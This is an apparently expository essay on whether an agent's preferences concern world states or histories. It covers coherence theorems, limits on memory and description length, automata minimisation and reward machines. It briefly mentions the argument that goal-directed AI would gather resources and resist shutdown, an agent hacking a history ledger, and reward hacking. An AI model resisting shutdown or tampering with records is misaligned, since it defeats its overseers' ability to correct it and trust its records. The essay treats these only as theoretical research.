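# Limits on memory size and description length as a test of whether an agent's preferences concern states or histories

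## Why claims about state-based preferences need a limit on memory

Decision theory describes an agent by what it would choose. If those choices are consistent enough, a utility function can summarize them by assigning each outcome a number, and the agent acts as though it were maximizing that number. The theory allows an outcome to be either a state (the condition of the world at one moment) or a history (the sequence of states and actions up to that moment). Wanting the kitchen clean by six is a preference about a state, while wanting to have cleaned it without help is a preference about a history, because the kitchen looks the same at six whether or not anyone helped.

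The distinction between preferences over states and preferences over histories is important in AI safety. In many arguments for worrying about advanced AI, the premise is that an agent cares how the world turns out, and the conclusion is that it would gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any outcome. This inference is much weaker for an agent that cares only about how it behaves along the way. So it would be useful to be able to make a falsifiable claim that a particular agent has preferences over states.

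A state can contain a record of the past. If the description of the world includes a complete record, every preference over histories becomes a preference over what the record contains. The claim that an agent's preferences concern states then fits every possible agent. One proposed remedy allows the record but limits it, so that a preference counts as state-based only if it can be expressed with a small memory, or one with a short description.

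### A house with two doors

A small example from the comments under Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, introduces the vocabulary. An agent stands at the front door or the side door of a house that contains Prize Room A and Prize Room B. Going straight on leads to Room A from the front door and to Room B from the side door. Turning leads to the other room. The process ends when the agent enters a room.

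The doors and rooms are the base states, which describe the world at one moment before any memory is added. There are four complete histories, because either door can lead to either room, but a history can end in only two states, A and B. A policy specifies the agent's action in every situation, including those that never arise, so a policy for this house must specify an action at both doors even if the agent only ever visits one.

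Utility can be defined here in several ways. A final-state utility depends only on the final room, with one number for Room A and one for Room B. A per-step reward assigns a number to each step, such as turning at the side door, and utility is the sum of these numbers. A utility over histories can give each of the four histories its own number. A preference is state-based if it treats any two histories that end in the same state alike. In this example, it must treat reaching Room A by the front door the same as reaching it by the side door.

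### Any policy maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed that assuming an agent maximizes a utility function over histories rules out no behavior. For any policy, let *U(h, a)* be 1 if *a* is the action the policy would take after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less in total, so the policy maximizes *U*.

Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, perhaps because someone has wired a random number generator to its motors. The robot hardly seems to have preferences in the ordinary sense, yet it perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch exactly as it occurs. A reader objected that a robot maximizing its twitching might still be dangerous, since it would have reason to guard against breaking down. Shah answered that this robot is not trying to maximize anything, and that if it breaks,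 its behavior fits a function that assigns utility 1 to breaking at that exact moment. Shah is right, but this also means that an observer can fit a utility function afterwards to whatever the robot does. Describing the robot as a utility maximizer therefore has no empirical content, because the description rules out no possible behavior.

The recipe needs a change to handle processes that can end early. Suppose the policy's first action ends the process, so that the policy collects 1 in total. An agent that disobeys once gets 0 for that step, but if it then follows the policy for ten more steps, it collects 10, more than it would get by obeying from the start. A commenter under Shah's post pointed this out and proposed that utility fall to 0 permanently after the first deviation. Shah agreed; he had been assuming a process that never ends. The version in *Defining and Characterizing Reward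 Hacking* (2022) avoids the problem by giving a reward of 0 for actions the policy takes and −1 for all others, so no later reward can make up for a deviation.

The commenter had also co-written *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which used much the same construction for an optimistic purpose. In that paper, *H* is the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends. If *H* is not empty, a reward function that gives 1 exactly when the history belongs to *H* makes the intended behavior optimal. This proves that a correct reward function exists, but it doesn't help find one, for the same reason that Shah's function doesn't help predict the robot.

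By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose choices among gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Shah argued that this doesn't imply that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue goals in the world, as many readers had thought. The theorem holds whether the outcomes are states or histories, and with histories every agent counts as maximizing expected utility. To conclude that an AI will be goal-directed, one needs a premise from outside the theorem about what the AI cares about, perhaps based on how people will choose to build and train such systems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepted Shah's argument as technically sound but objected that it missed an important connection between coherent choice and goal-direction. People were still debating the missing premise in 2026.

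AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, noted that others had made Shah's basic observation before him. Among philosophers, Dreier (1996) met the same difficulty, which he called fine individuation, in *Rational preference*, where he asked what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality. Suppose a person chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. These choices form a cycle, which the axiom of transitivity forbids, only if the same option can be offered on different days. The Y offered on Monday came at a different time and against a different alternative from the Y offered on Tuesday, and if they count as two options, there is no cycle.

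Options can always be split this way, so no pattern of choices could prove that someone has intransitive preferences, and the axioms could become trivial. Dreier's solution was to ask people whether they had been drawing such fine distinctions when they chose, which requires evidence beyond their behavior. Philosophers still discuss the problem. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines attempts to defend transitivity against counterexamples by describing outcomes in more detail, and considers John Broome's warning that this can leave the requirements of rationality vacuous. Splitting an option according to the circumstances of the choice is analogous to splitting a state by including the history in it.

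### What a final-state utility rules out

If utility depends only on the state in which the process ends, it can account for just two of the house's four deterministic policies.

| Policy | From the front door | From the side door | Final-state utilities that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Room A | A | A | A at least as good as B |
| Always Room B | B | B | B at least as good as A |
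| Always straight on | A | B | only A and B equal |
| Always turn | B | A | only A and B equal |

Every policy is optimal under a utility that assigns both rooms the same value, so such a utility does not explain the agent's choice of policy. The claim that the agent has a non-trivial final-state utility therefore rules out the last two rows.

Wentworth and Lorell proved a general version. In their setting each action has one definite result, the agent sees the whole state, and the process runs to a fixed time *T*, with value attaching only to the state at *T*. The theorem is that some policies are optimal for no assignment of values to final states except the uniform one, and it identifies which policies these are. In outline:

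1. Work backwards from the end. Let *V(s, t)* be the best final value that the agent can still reach from state *s* at time *t*. At time *T* this is the utility of *s*. At earlier times it equals the highest *V(s′, t+1)* among the states *s′* that the agent can reach in one step.
2. A policy is optimal exactly when, from every state, it moves to a reachable next state with the highest *V*.
3. Suppose that A and B are both one step away from each of two different states. If an optimal policy moves to A from one of them, then *V(A) ≥ V(B)*. If it moves to B from the other, then *V(B) ≥ V(A)*. So *V(A) = V(B)*.
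4. Follow the policy onward from A to the final state it reaches, and do the same from B. Because the policy is optimal, those final states have the values *V(A)* and *V(B)*, so they are worth the same.
5. These equalities chain together. If they link every final state to every other, only the uniform utility is left. If they don't, the final states fall into groups. The policy's choices between groups put the groups in an order (a cycle would just force more equalities), and numbering them in that order gives a non-uniform utility for which the policy is optimal.

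In one example, an agent can reach every state from every other, and its policy is to always stay put. From X it picks X over Y, and from Y it picks Y over X. If its preferences concern only final states, all states must therefore have equal value. The final state doesn't record whether the agent has moved, so these values can't represent a preference for not having moved. This result is slightly odd, because staying where you are seems an intelligible thing to want.

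The theorem excludes less than one might hope because a utility function can contain ties. Suppose an agent has one move left and can reach any of three states from each of them. Of the 27 possible policies, only the 6 that send the three states to three different destinations require all three to have equal utility. A policy that uses two destinations and never the third is optimal for a utility function that ranks those two joint first. To exclude more, the claim must also restrict ties.

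Wentworth and Lorell also warn that the proof fails under uncertainty, when the agent cannot see the whole state. The proof does not require an exactly optimal policy, though. If the policy is only nearly optimal, a conflict over A and B shows that their values are close instead of equal.

The reward must be zero before time *T*. If earlier rewards are unrestricted, any policy can again be made optimal by rewarding whatever it does now enough to outweigh everything later. The reward in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* depends only on the current state and action, so it accounts for any policy that looks only at the current state. It needs no added memory, so the proposed limit on memory cannot restrict it. Rewards at a few intermediate times do little harm, as the discussion under the theorem showed. The theorem then applies to the long stretches between them, where nothing the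 agent does earns a reward directly.

### Prize rooms that remember the door

The agent that always goes straight on reaches Room A from the front door and Room B from the side door. If we use only the base states, the front-door choice requires A to be at least as good as B, and the side-door choice requires the reverse. A utility function over final states can therefore fit both choices only if it gives every final state the same value.

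If the state also records which door the agent used, there are four final states instead of two, because Room A by the front door and Room A by the side door are different states. A utility function that depends only on the final state can then assign 3 to each room when the agent has reached it by going straight, and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is now to go to A from the front door and to B from the side door, which is what the agent does.

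The theorem is still true in the enlarged house, but it does not constrain the agent's choices there. Step 3 needs two states from which the agent faces the same pair of options, and after the change the doors no longer share any options. The theorem constrains choices only where different histories lead to the same state. If every state stores its whole history, only one history leads to each state, so no choice conflicts with another.

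A record of this kind is an augmentation, which is a memory added to the base state and updated by a fixed rule as events occur. This one has two memory states, front and side. Having only one memory state is the same as having no added memory. The preference for going straight on has a memory size of 2, because no smaller memory makes it state-based. A full diary needs far more memory. In a world of ten states, each reachable from all ten, it could contain any of 10^20 sequences of states after twenty moves from a known start.

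Paths can also fail to merge even when no memory has been added. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* observed that if the process always starts in the same place and its paths only branch, then every path is the best way to reach its endpoint. A single observed run also has no merging paths. Someone who sees the agent enter by the front door and go to Room A learns nothing about what it does after entering by the side door, so they can't see the conflict in its policy.

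The laws of physics lose no information at the microscopic level, so a preference never to use one's little finger corresponds, in principle, to some extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. The commenter thought this an irrelevant technicality, because different routes do lead to the same endpoint at any level that people can measure. For example, an agent that cares about the contents of a history ledger on that date could do as it liked for 25 years and then hack the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, the commenter would call this a preference about trajectories, implemented through a state. Shah similarly doubted that world states would rescue the arguments he was criticizing unless the states were very coarse and included only the features that people care about. The amount of memory a preference needs therefore depends on what the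 base state already contains.

### Limiting the memory

Forbidding added memory altogether would be too strict. An agent whose task is to deliver a parcel and return home needs to know, when it gets there, whether it has made the delivery. A base state that lists only the agent's position doesn't include that information, but that would be a strange reason to deny that the agent cares about outcomes.

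The solution is to fix the base state and limit any augmentation of it, either by its number of memory states or by its description length (the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language). A preference then counts as state-based if some augmentation within the limit makes it so. In the house example, a limit of one memory state excludes the agent that always goes straight on, but a limit of two includes it. If the augmentation could be a diary of unlimited size, no preference would be excluded. The limit needs care, because even a single bit that records whether the agent has ever departed from its policy can have much of the same effect as a diary.

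The commenter who had repaired Shah's construction also made an early appeal to complexity, which they thought could restore most of the arguments Shah was criticizing. A policy that responds to histories in an effectively random way is like a look-up table larger than the physical universe, which nobody can build. The systems that people do build must lie some way from that extreme, closer to caring about states. The commenter compared caring about states to putting an equivalence relation on histories, which means sorting histories into groups and treating all the members of a group alike, and a memory state is such a group.

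Shah answered that "you could have the randomly twitching robot", which is cheap to build and contains no table. He accepted the broader point to the extent that it rested on economic efficiency, which is a separate argument about which systems people have reason to build.

The two complexity limits seem to measure different things, since one applies to the robot's policy and the other to the utility function fitted to its behavior. A robot that twitches at random can run a short program. But a utility function that singles out the twitches it actually made, from all those it might have made, has to list them, and a thousand twitches decided by coin flips take about a thousand bits. The robot therefore passes a limit on the complexity of its policy but fails one on the complexity of the fitted utility function. A robot that twitches at every step passes both, because its program is short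 and its utility function is hardly longer.

The appeal to complexity came up again in the comments under *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. One commenter estimated that, for an agent that follows moral rules regardless of consequences, a criterion over whole histories that reproduced its behavior would very likely take about 2^(10^80) bits to write down. Another doubted that even an arbitrary physical system would need nearly that many. Shah's construction supports the second commenter, because the utility function it produces is just the policy plus a line or two of instructions. If the agent's rules fit on a page, so does the criterion over histories. A limit on description length can therefore allow a preference that depends on the whole history, provided the dependence is simple to state.

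## Finding the smallest memory that makes a preference state-based

To apply a limit on memory, one has to know how much memory a preference needs. Automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies machines with a finite number of internal states, provides a way to work this out. One treats two histories as the same if no later events could reveal a difference between them, and then counts the distinct histories that remain.

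### The procedure

The calculation has five steps.

1. Fix the base state.
2. Fix the events that the memory may read, such as which door the agent used.
3. Fix the continuations, which are the sequences of actions and events that could follow a history.
4. Group the histories. Two histories belong together if they end in the same base state and no common continuation separates them. A continuation separates two histories if, once it has followed both, the preference values them differently.
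5. Count the groups for each base state. The largest count is the memory size.

For the agent that always goes straight on, the house with two doors gives six groups. Two contain histories that have only reached a door, one for each door. The other four are the complete histories, which stay separate because the agent values each room differently depending on the door, and nothing can follow once the process has ended. No base state has more than two groups, which confirms the memory size of 2.

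The memory can't be smaller than the largest count, because two histories that end in the same base state but belong to different groups need different memory states. It doesn't have to be larger either. The base state already distinguishes Room A from Room B, so the same two memory states can serve in both rooms. (This assumes that the rule for updating the memory can take the base state into account. A memory that reads only a few selected events may need more states.)

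The first three steps all affect the answer. If the base state recorded the door, the memory size would be 1. If the memory could read only that the agent had entered a room, no memory would be large enough. The continuations should include ones the agent would never choose, because its preference ranks those too.

### Equal totals, equal rewards or equal rankings

Step 4 depends on what it means to value two histories differently. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each coin it picks up, and the base state shows only where the robot and the remaining coins are. A history with seven coins is worth 4 points more than a history with three if both continue in the same way. If the state has to determine the robot's total utility, the memory must count coins, and a robot with time to collect up to 20 coins needs 21 memory states. If the state only has to determine later rewards, one memory state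 is enough, because the next coin is worth 1 point however many the robot has already collected.

A weaker comparison uses only the agent's ranking of its options. Suppose the gate the robot enters by determines whether every coin is worth 1 point or 2. Predicting later rewards then takes two memory states, one for each coin value. But the robot ranks its options the same way whichever gate it used, so a memory that only has to support the ranking still needs just one state.

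Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, stated the weakest and strongest of these requirements as axioms. Under memorylessness, an agent ranks the possible futures from a state the same way regardless of what came before. Under path-obliviousness, two trajectories with the same start and end are equally good. They give chess and freestyle swimming as examples of activities where only the result matters, and gymnastics and diving as examples where the whole performance matters. The coin-collecting robot satisfies memorylessness but not path-obliviousness, because it prefers the route with more coins even when both routes end in the same place.

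A final-state utility requires the strict comparison of totals, whereas research on reward machines compares later rewards. The two comparisons produce the same groups for a task that gives a single reward, on completion.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

A finite automaton reads events one at a time and moves between a finite number of states. Some of these are accepting states, and the automaton accepts a sequence of events if it finishes in one of them. A set of sequences is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the sequences in it. For example, the sequences in which an agent fetches coffee and later reaches the office form a regular set.

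In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about how many states such an automaton needs. Two sequences belong to the same class if adding the same continuation to both always gives two sequences that are both in the set or both outside it. The set is regular exactly when there are finitely many classes, and the smallest deterministic automaton that accepts it has one state for each class.

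If two sequences bring an automaton to the same state, it will treat them identically from then on, so they must belong to the same class. An automaton therefore needs at least one state per class. One per class is also enough, because the classes themselves can serve as states. This works because adding the same event to the end of two equivalent sequences leaves them equivalent, a property that Bassino, David and Nicaud (2009) call right invariance in *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm*. If some continuation separated the longer sequences, the added event followed by that continuation would have separated the original ones.

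This also explains why the smallest automaton is unique except for the names of its states. If an automaton has exactly as many states as there are classes, each state matches one class, and the classes determine every transition between states.

This applies to preferences if levels of utility replace acceptance and rejection, and histories that end in different base states are always kept in separate groups. The groups are then unique, but the memory states can be labelled in more than one way. In the house, the memory can record either "front" or "side", or it can record "straight" or "turned". Both schemes produce the same six groups, although a history in which the agent enters Room B by the front door is labelled "front" under one and "turned" under the other.

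Moore's algorithm, a form of partition refinement, can reduce a working machine to the smallest one that does the same job. For example, it can shrink a machine that checks whether an agent has visited both Room A and Room B but needlessly records the order. That machine has five states: nothing visited, A only, B only, A then B, and B then A.

1. Separate the finished states from the unfinished ones. "A then B" and "B then A" form one block, and the other three states form another.
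2. Look one event ahead. A visit to B finishes the task from "A only" but not from "nothing visited" or "B only". A visit to A finishes it only from "B only". The three unfinished states therefore split up. The two finished states stay together, because no later event changes anything.
3. Repeat until no block splits. Here that happens on the next pass, and four states remain.

For an automaton with *n* states, the blocks need at most *n* − 2 refinements after the initial split. Each takes time proportional to *n*, so the worst case is quadratic. Hopcroft's algorithm uses a better rule for choosing which blocks to split, and its worst-case time is proportional to *n* log *n*. Bassino and colleagues proved that Moore's simpler method also achieves *n* log *n* on average, if every automaton of a given size is equally likely. The calculation therefore takes little time once the automaton is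 known, but for a real agent we would first have to obtain the automaton.

### Haskell's preference-augmented state

The Myhill–Nerode theorem concerns definite sequences of events. An agent facing risk chooses between plans with uncertain results, and what it carries over from the past may be a continuous quantity, such as a habit. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (William Haskell, 2026) extends the grouping of histories to such agents.

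His agent decides how much to consume in each of a finite number of periods. Meanwhile a physical state, such as boom or crash, changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current value. The agent's preferences compare combinations of a history and a plan for the remaining periods. They can therefore rank the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. Two histories are equivalent if they meet three conditions:

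1. They end in the same physical state.
2. The agent is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both.
3. They remain equivalent after one more period with the same consumption and the same new physical state.

The definition works backwards from complete histories. Two complete histories are equivalent if they have the same utility. Equivalence in each period then determines which histories are equivalent one period earlier, back to the start.

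The third condition is necessary because of risk, though it would be redundant for a finite automaton. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely tomorrow. After one history, rain would add 2 to the agent's utility and sun would add nothing. After another, sun would add 2 and rain nothing. An agent that maximizes expected utility gains 1 on average in both cases, so it is indifferent between the two histories under every plan. But once tomorrow's weather is known, the two histories will differ in utility, and a memory that had merged them couldn't be updated correctly.

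The resulting groups are what Haskell calls the canonical preference-augmented state. It consists of the physical state together with whatever in the past still matters to the agent's preferences. Haskell proved that the agent's utility can then be calculated one period at a time:

*U(x, f) = W(x, c, M(x, u′))*

Here *x* is the augmented state, *f* is the plan and *c* is the consumption that *f* prescribes now. The list *u′* gives the utility of continuing from each possible physical state in the next period. The risk aggregator *M* reduces this list to a single number, for example by taking its expected value, and the time aggregator *W* combines that number with the value of consuming *c* now.

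One of Haskell's examples is an agent that values consumption only to the extent that it exceeds a habit level *z*. After a period in which the agent consumes *c*, the new habit level is *αz + (1 − α)c*. Suppose *α* is one half and the habit level starts at 4. If the agent consumes 8 and then 2, its habit level rises to 6 and falls back to 4. If it consumes 4 twice, its habit level stays at 4. If these two histories end in the same physical state, they are equivalent, because they leave the agent with the same habit level. The memory therefore needs to hold only the habit level, not the list of past consumption.

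The canonical state draws the fewest distinctions between histories. Any other memory that supports the same period-by-period calculation must separate all the histories that the canonical state separates. The states that such a memory can reach translate into canonical states in exactly one way, and if the memory makes no extra distinctions, the two are the same apart from labels. This holds relative to one chosen numerical utility for the agent's preferences. Haskell also holds the physical state fixed, so its details stay in the description even if the agent doesn't care about them.

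The memory with the fewest distinctions can still have infinitely many states. A habit level is a single number, but it can take infinitely many values, so the agent with a habit has an infinite memory if we count states.

Haskell's continuity assumption makes it harder still to count memory states. It requires that a slight change in past consumption never cause a sudden jump in the agent's preferences. Consumption varies smoothly in his model, but a memory with finitely many states can only change in jumps, so it can't depend on past consumption at all. It can record whether there has ever been a crash, because there are only finitely many physical states, but it can't record whether the agent ever consumed more than 5 units. Since the agent controls only its consumption, no finite memory in this model can record what the agent has done.

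A robot's memory of whether it has fetched the coffee is such a record. Haskell's three conditions still show how to group histories when outcomes are uncertain, but his theorem as it stands doesn't cover the robot. The theorem also assumes that the agent never disagrees with its later self about a plan, and that the range of plans is rich enough for each risky plan to be matched by a guaranteed outcome. Haskell leaves infinite horizons to future work.

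### Separating beliefs from tastes

Memory can affect what an agent expects or what it wants. For example, an agent may remember where it has found prizes before but care only about having a prize at the end. Counting that memory as evidence that its preferences concern the past would be misleading.

Haskell uses the two aggregators to make this separation. Two memories are belief-equivalent if the risk aggregator *M* evaluates every uncertain future the same way under both, and taste-equivalent if the time aggregator *W* combines present and future the same way under both. Grouping memories by belief equivalence gives a belief coordinate, and grouping them by taste equivalence gives a taste coordinate. The agent with a habit has only a taste coordinate, while an agent learning which of several models of the world is correct has only a belief coordinate, which consists of the probabilities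 it currently assigns to the models.

The method needs two more assumptions. Rectangularity requires the same range of memory values to be available in every physical state. The house's two rooms satisfy this because each has two groups, but a third room reachable only from the front door would have one group and violate it. Exhaustiveness requires any two different memories to differ in beliefs or in tastes, so that the two coordinates together identify the memory.

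Even then, the separation depends on how one matches the memory values in one physical state with those in another. One can match them in different ways, just as one can label the histories in the house by "front" and "side" or by "straight" and "turned". The separation also depends on how one extends the aggregators beyond the cases that the agent's preferences determine, when there is more than one way to do so.

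Haskell gives anxiety as an example where beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. His anxious agent remembers one number, which is both the probability it assigns to a disaster and a source of distress. The agent may behave cautiously because it expects a disaster or because it dislikes being anxious, and its behavior might not reveal which. So for some agents it may be impossible to tell from behavior how much of their memory belongs to their preferences.

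### Reward machines

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Programmers usually make each reward Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues studied finite automata whose rewards also depend on earlier events.

A reward machine starts in one memory state and moves to others when specified events occur. Each memory state has its own reward function, which applies while the machine is in that state. The machine may also have terminal states, which end the task and which Toro Icarte and colleagues list separately from the other memory states. To act well, the agent has to consider both the state of its environment and the state of the machine.

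How much memory a reward needs depends on its pattern:

- One memory state covers every Markovian reward, because the reward function attached to it can already depend on the current state, the action and the next state.
- A finite number of memory states covers any reward that depends on the past only through regular patterns, which include sequences, loops and conditions.
- No reward machine covers a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the agent has reached a certain place. Counting up to a fixed maximum is possible, with one memory state for each number.

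The number of states a machine needs also depends on how it issues rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine that issues plain numbers instead of reward functions sometimes needs fewer states if it attaches the numbers to moves between states instead of to the states. The memory sizes of two preferences are therefore comparable only if both machines follow the same convention.

Programmers often want to reward several things at once. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi consider rewards that each attach a number to a condition on the history, such as closing every door immediately after opening it, or getting permission before entering a restricted area. They build an automaton to track each condition and add the current states of all the automata to the state of the world. Every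 reward is Markovian in the resulting extended decision process.

They proved that if each automaton is as small as possible, the extended process is too. If two different combined states were equivalent, their components would be equivalent in each automaton, so at least one automaton would contain two different but equivalent states. A minimal automaton contains no such pair. A programmer can therefore add a new reward by adding one minimal automaton, without minimizing the whole system again.

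The theorem requires the process to track which conditions the agent has met, not just the total reward. Suppose one reward pays 1 point at each step if the agent has visited Room A an odd number of times, and another pays 1 point if the number is even. The automaton that tracks each condition needs two states, which makes four combinations, but only two can occur because the automata change together. The total reward at each step is always 1, so tracking only the total would require no memory.

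The proof also compares the automata on every possible sequence of events, including sequences that may never occur. For example, the base state might show whether the robot is holding coffee, and the robot might be unable to ever put the coffee down. An automaton that records whether the robot has ever held coffee would then be redundant, even if it is minimal on its own. The theorem therefore gives the smallest memory for tracking a set of conditions separately, which can be larger than the memory needed for the preference as a whole.

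### Four tasks

Suppose rooms open off a corridor and the base state records only the agent's location. Each of the first three tasks gives 1 point on completion and then ends. The last task depends on which of two rooms the agent has visited more often by the time the process stops.

| Task | Memory states, not counting the terminal state | Memory states, counting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee, then reach the office | 2 | 3 |
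| Visit 10 rooms in a fixed order | 10 | 11 |
| Visit 10 rooms in any order | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| Visit A more often than B | No finite number | No finite number |

In the coffee task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent can reach the corridor with or without coffee, but walking on to the office completes the task only if it has coffee. The memory must therefore distinguish these two histories. Nothing else about the past matters, so two memory states are enough. In one version, breaking a decoration ends the task without a reward. This adds no memory state that the agent can occupy while the task is running. If the agent could continue after breaking a decoration, the memory would need a third state to record the failure.

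For 10 rooms in a fixed order, the memory has to record how many rooms the agent has visited in the right order, from 0 to 9. Suppose one agent has visited three and another has visited four. Visiting rooms 5 to 10 in order completes the task for the second agent but not for the first, so the two counts need different memory states. The same reasoning applies to any two counts, so 10 rooms require 10 states. The number of states grows linearly with the number of rooms, and 100 rooms require 100. This assumes that visits out of turn have no effect. If one such visit ruined the task without ending it, the memory would need an extra state.

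If the agent may visit the rooms in any order, its memory has to record which rooms it has visited. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of visited rooms, including the complete set that ends the task. Each set needs its own memory state. For example, if one agent has visited rooms 1 and 2, another has visited rooms 1 and 3, and both then visit every room except room 3, only the second agent completes the task.

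Grouping the histories removes the most states by ignoring the order of the visits, which doesn't matter. A memory that recorded the order of first visits would need 9,864,101 states, and merging the equivalent ones leaves 1,024. That number still doubles with each additional room, so 20 rooms need over a million.

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, identified this growth as a practical obstacle to training agents. When *N* subtasks can be done in any order, an ordinary reward machine has 2^*N* states and the agent may have to explore up to *N*! orders, which for 10 rooms is 3,628,800. They also describe a more compact machine for collecting and delivering boxes, which tracks the number of boxes left with a numerical variable and has only two states before completion, however many boxes there are. But each of those states covers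 many stages of progress, so the agent would keep overwriting what it had learned, and Levina and colleagues have to expand the machine before the agent can learn from it. The variable makes the task easier to write down, but the agent still has to remember which subtasks are left.

A preference for visiting A more often than B requires unlimited memory. If one agent has visited A three times and another has visited it five times, and neither has visited B, then three visits to B would leave the first with equal counts and the second with more visits to A. The memory must therefore distinguish their histories. The same argument applies to any two different leads, and a lead can be any size, so the memory must distinguish infinitely many groups of histories.

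A deadline makes the number of groups finite. Suppose the agent makes exactly 20 visits, each to A or B, and the base state shows how many it has made. After 10 visits, its lead can be any even number from −10 to 10, which gives 11 groups. After more visits, some leads are too large to reverse, and these merge with one another, so the number of groups never exceeds 11. With 1,000 visits, the maximum would be 501. Given a deadline and a finite number of possible events, every preference has a finite memory size. This one is distinguished by a memory size that keeps growing as the deadline moves further away.

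A machine with a counter can handle such preferences. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) describes reward machines with one or more counters, which rise or fall as events occur and affect what the machine does next. In the A and B task, a single counter can store the size of the lead, and an ordinary memory state can record which room is ahead. The list of instructions is then finite, but each value of the counter is a different memory state, so the memory size is still infinite.

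*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack instead, a list that the machine can change only at the top. In one task, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine adds each outward move to the stack and removes it when the agent makes the opposite move on the way back. With four directions, a stack of up to 10 moves can have 1,398,101 different contents. The agent can choose every move correctly by looking only at the top of the stack, which has five possible values (one of the four directions, or nothing). But the machine must store the whole route to check whether the agent has retraced it, so an observer who looked at one move at a time could greatly underestimate the memory that the preference needs.

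## Choosing between the number of memory states and description length

The number of memory states doesn't measure how complicated the memory's update rule is. A memory with only two states can have an update rule that takes a book to write down, so a limit on memory size is much weaker than it looks.

### One bit that makes almost any policy optimal

Take any deterministic policy that chooses its action from the base state alone. Now add a single bit of memory, a deviation flag, which works like this:

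1. The flag starts at 1.
2. It stays at 1 as long as the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes.
3. It drops to 0 the first time the agent does anything else, and stays there for good.

Let the final utility equal the flag's value. While the flag is 1, following the policy to the end yields a utility of 1 and any departure yields 0, so the policy's action is the only optimal one. Once the flag is 0, every action leads to a utility of 0, so the policy's action is as good as any other. The policy is therefore optimal from every state, and the preference needs only two memory states.

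The theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* left some policies, such as always staying put, with only the uniform utility. If such a policy depends only on the base state, the flag provides a non-uniform utility for it. Restricting ties doesn't help much either, because there are no ties until the agent has deviated.

If a policy uses *k* memory states, the augmentation needs at most *k* + 1. It can copy the policy's memory for as long as the agent follows the policy, and use one more state to record that the agent has deviated. For example, a robot that tries the left door and the right door on alternate visits has to remember which door it tried last, so its policy uses two memory states and the augmentation needs at most three. A limit of *m* memory states on the augmentation can therefore only exclude policies that use at least *m*.

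The toy theorem also allows policies that depend on the time. If the base state includes the time, the flag is still enough. Otherwise the memory also needs a clock. A process of 20 moves with a different rule for each move then needs up to 21 memory states, 20 for the clock values and one for "deviated".

### Where the complexity goes

The flag's update rule has to specify which action the policy prescribes in each base state, so the rule contains the whole policy. With 1,000 base states and 4 actions, each prescription takes 2 bits, and an arbitrary policy takes 2,000 bits to write down.

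No encoding can make the descriptions of most of these policies much shorter. There are 2^2,000 policies, but fewer than 2^1,990 descriptions shorter than 1,990 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description that saves at least 11 bits. The number of memory states doesn't measure description length, because the flag has two states whether the policy is "always go straight on" or a random table.

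A preference can also need many memory states but have a short description. Suppose an agent wants the number of times it presses a button to be divisible by 1,024. This takes 1,024 memory states, one for each possible remainder. But the rule for updating the memory is "add 1 at each press, and go back to 0 after 1,023", which takes one line.

One can put a price on an arbitrary memory by writing out its transition table. For each of *k* memory states and each of *σ* input symbols (the distinct events that the memory can read), the table must name the next memory state. Naming one of *k* states takes log2 *k* bits, so the whole table takes

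*k · σ · log2 k* bits.

This is only an upper bound, because a table does not exploit regularities. The flag reads one of 4,000 pairs of a base state and an action, so its table takes 8,000 bits, four times as many as the policy takes. The gap is far larger for the task of visiting 10 rooms in any order.

| Memory | Memory states | Transition table | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation flag for a typical policy | 2 | 8,000 bits | About 2,000 bits |
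| Counter modulo 1,024 | 1,024 | 10,240 bits | One line |
| Which of 10 rooms the agent has visited | 1,024 | 102,400 bits | One line |

A limit of 100 memory states would allow the flag and rule out the other two memories. A limit of 1,000 bits on the shortest description of each memory would rule out the flag and allow the other two. The second result seems closer to the purpose of the limit, because the flag is a way to fit a utility to behavior after the fact, whereas someone might really want to visit ten rooms.

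### Kolmogorov complexity and two-part codes

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it in some fixed programming language. Changing the language changes *K* by at most a constant, though the constant can matter when the descriptions are short. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) suggests that one way to measure the complexity of an AI agent's goal is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. For practical use, the paper offers a qualitative scale, which runs from a single goal that the agent pursues directly to goals with many subgoals that it has to balance.

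It makes sense to fall back on a qualitative scale because no program can compute *K* for every object. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would also be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints an object gives an upper bound on its complexity, but we generally can't prove that no shorter program exists.

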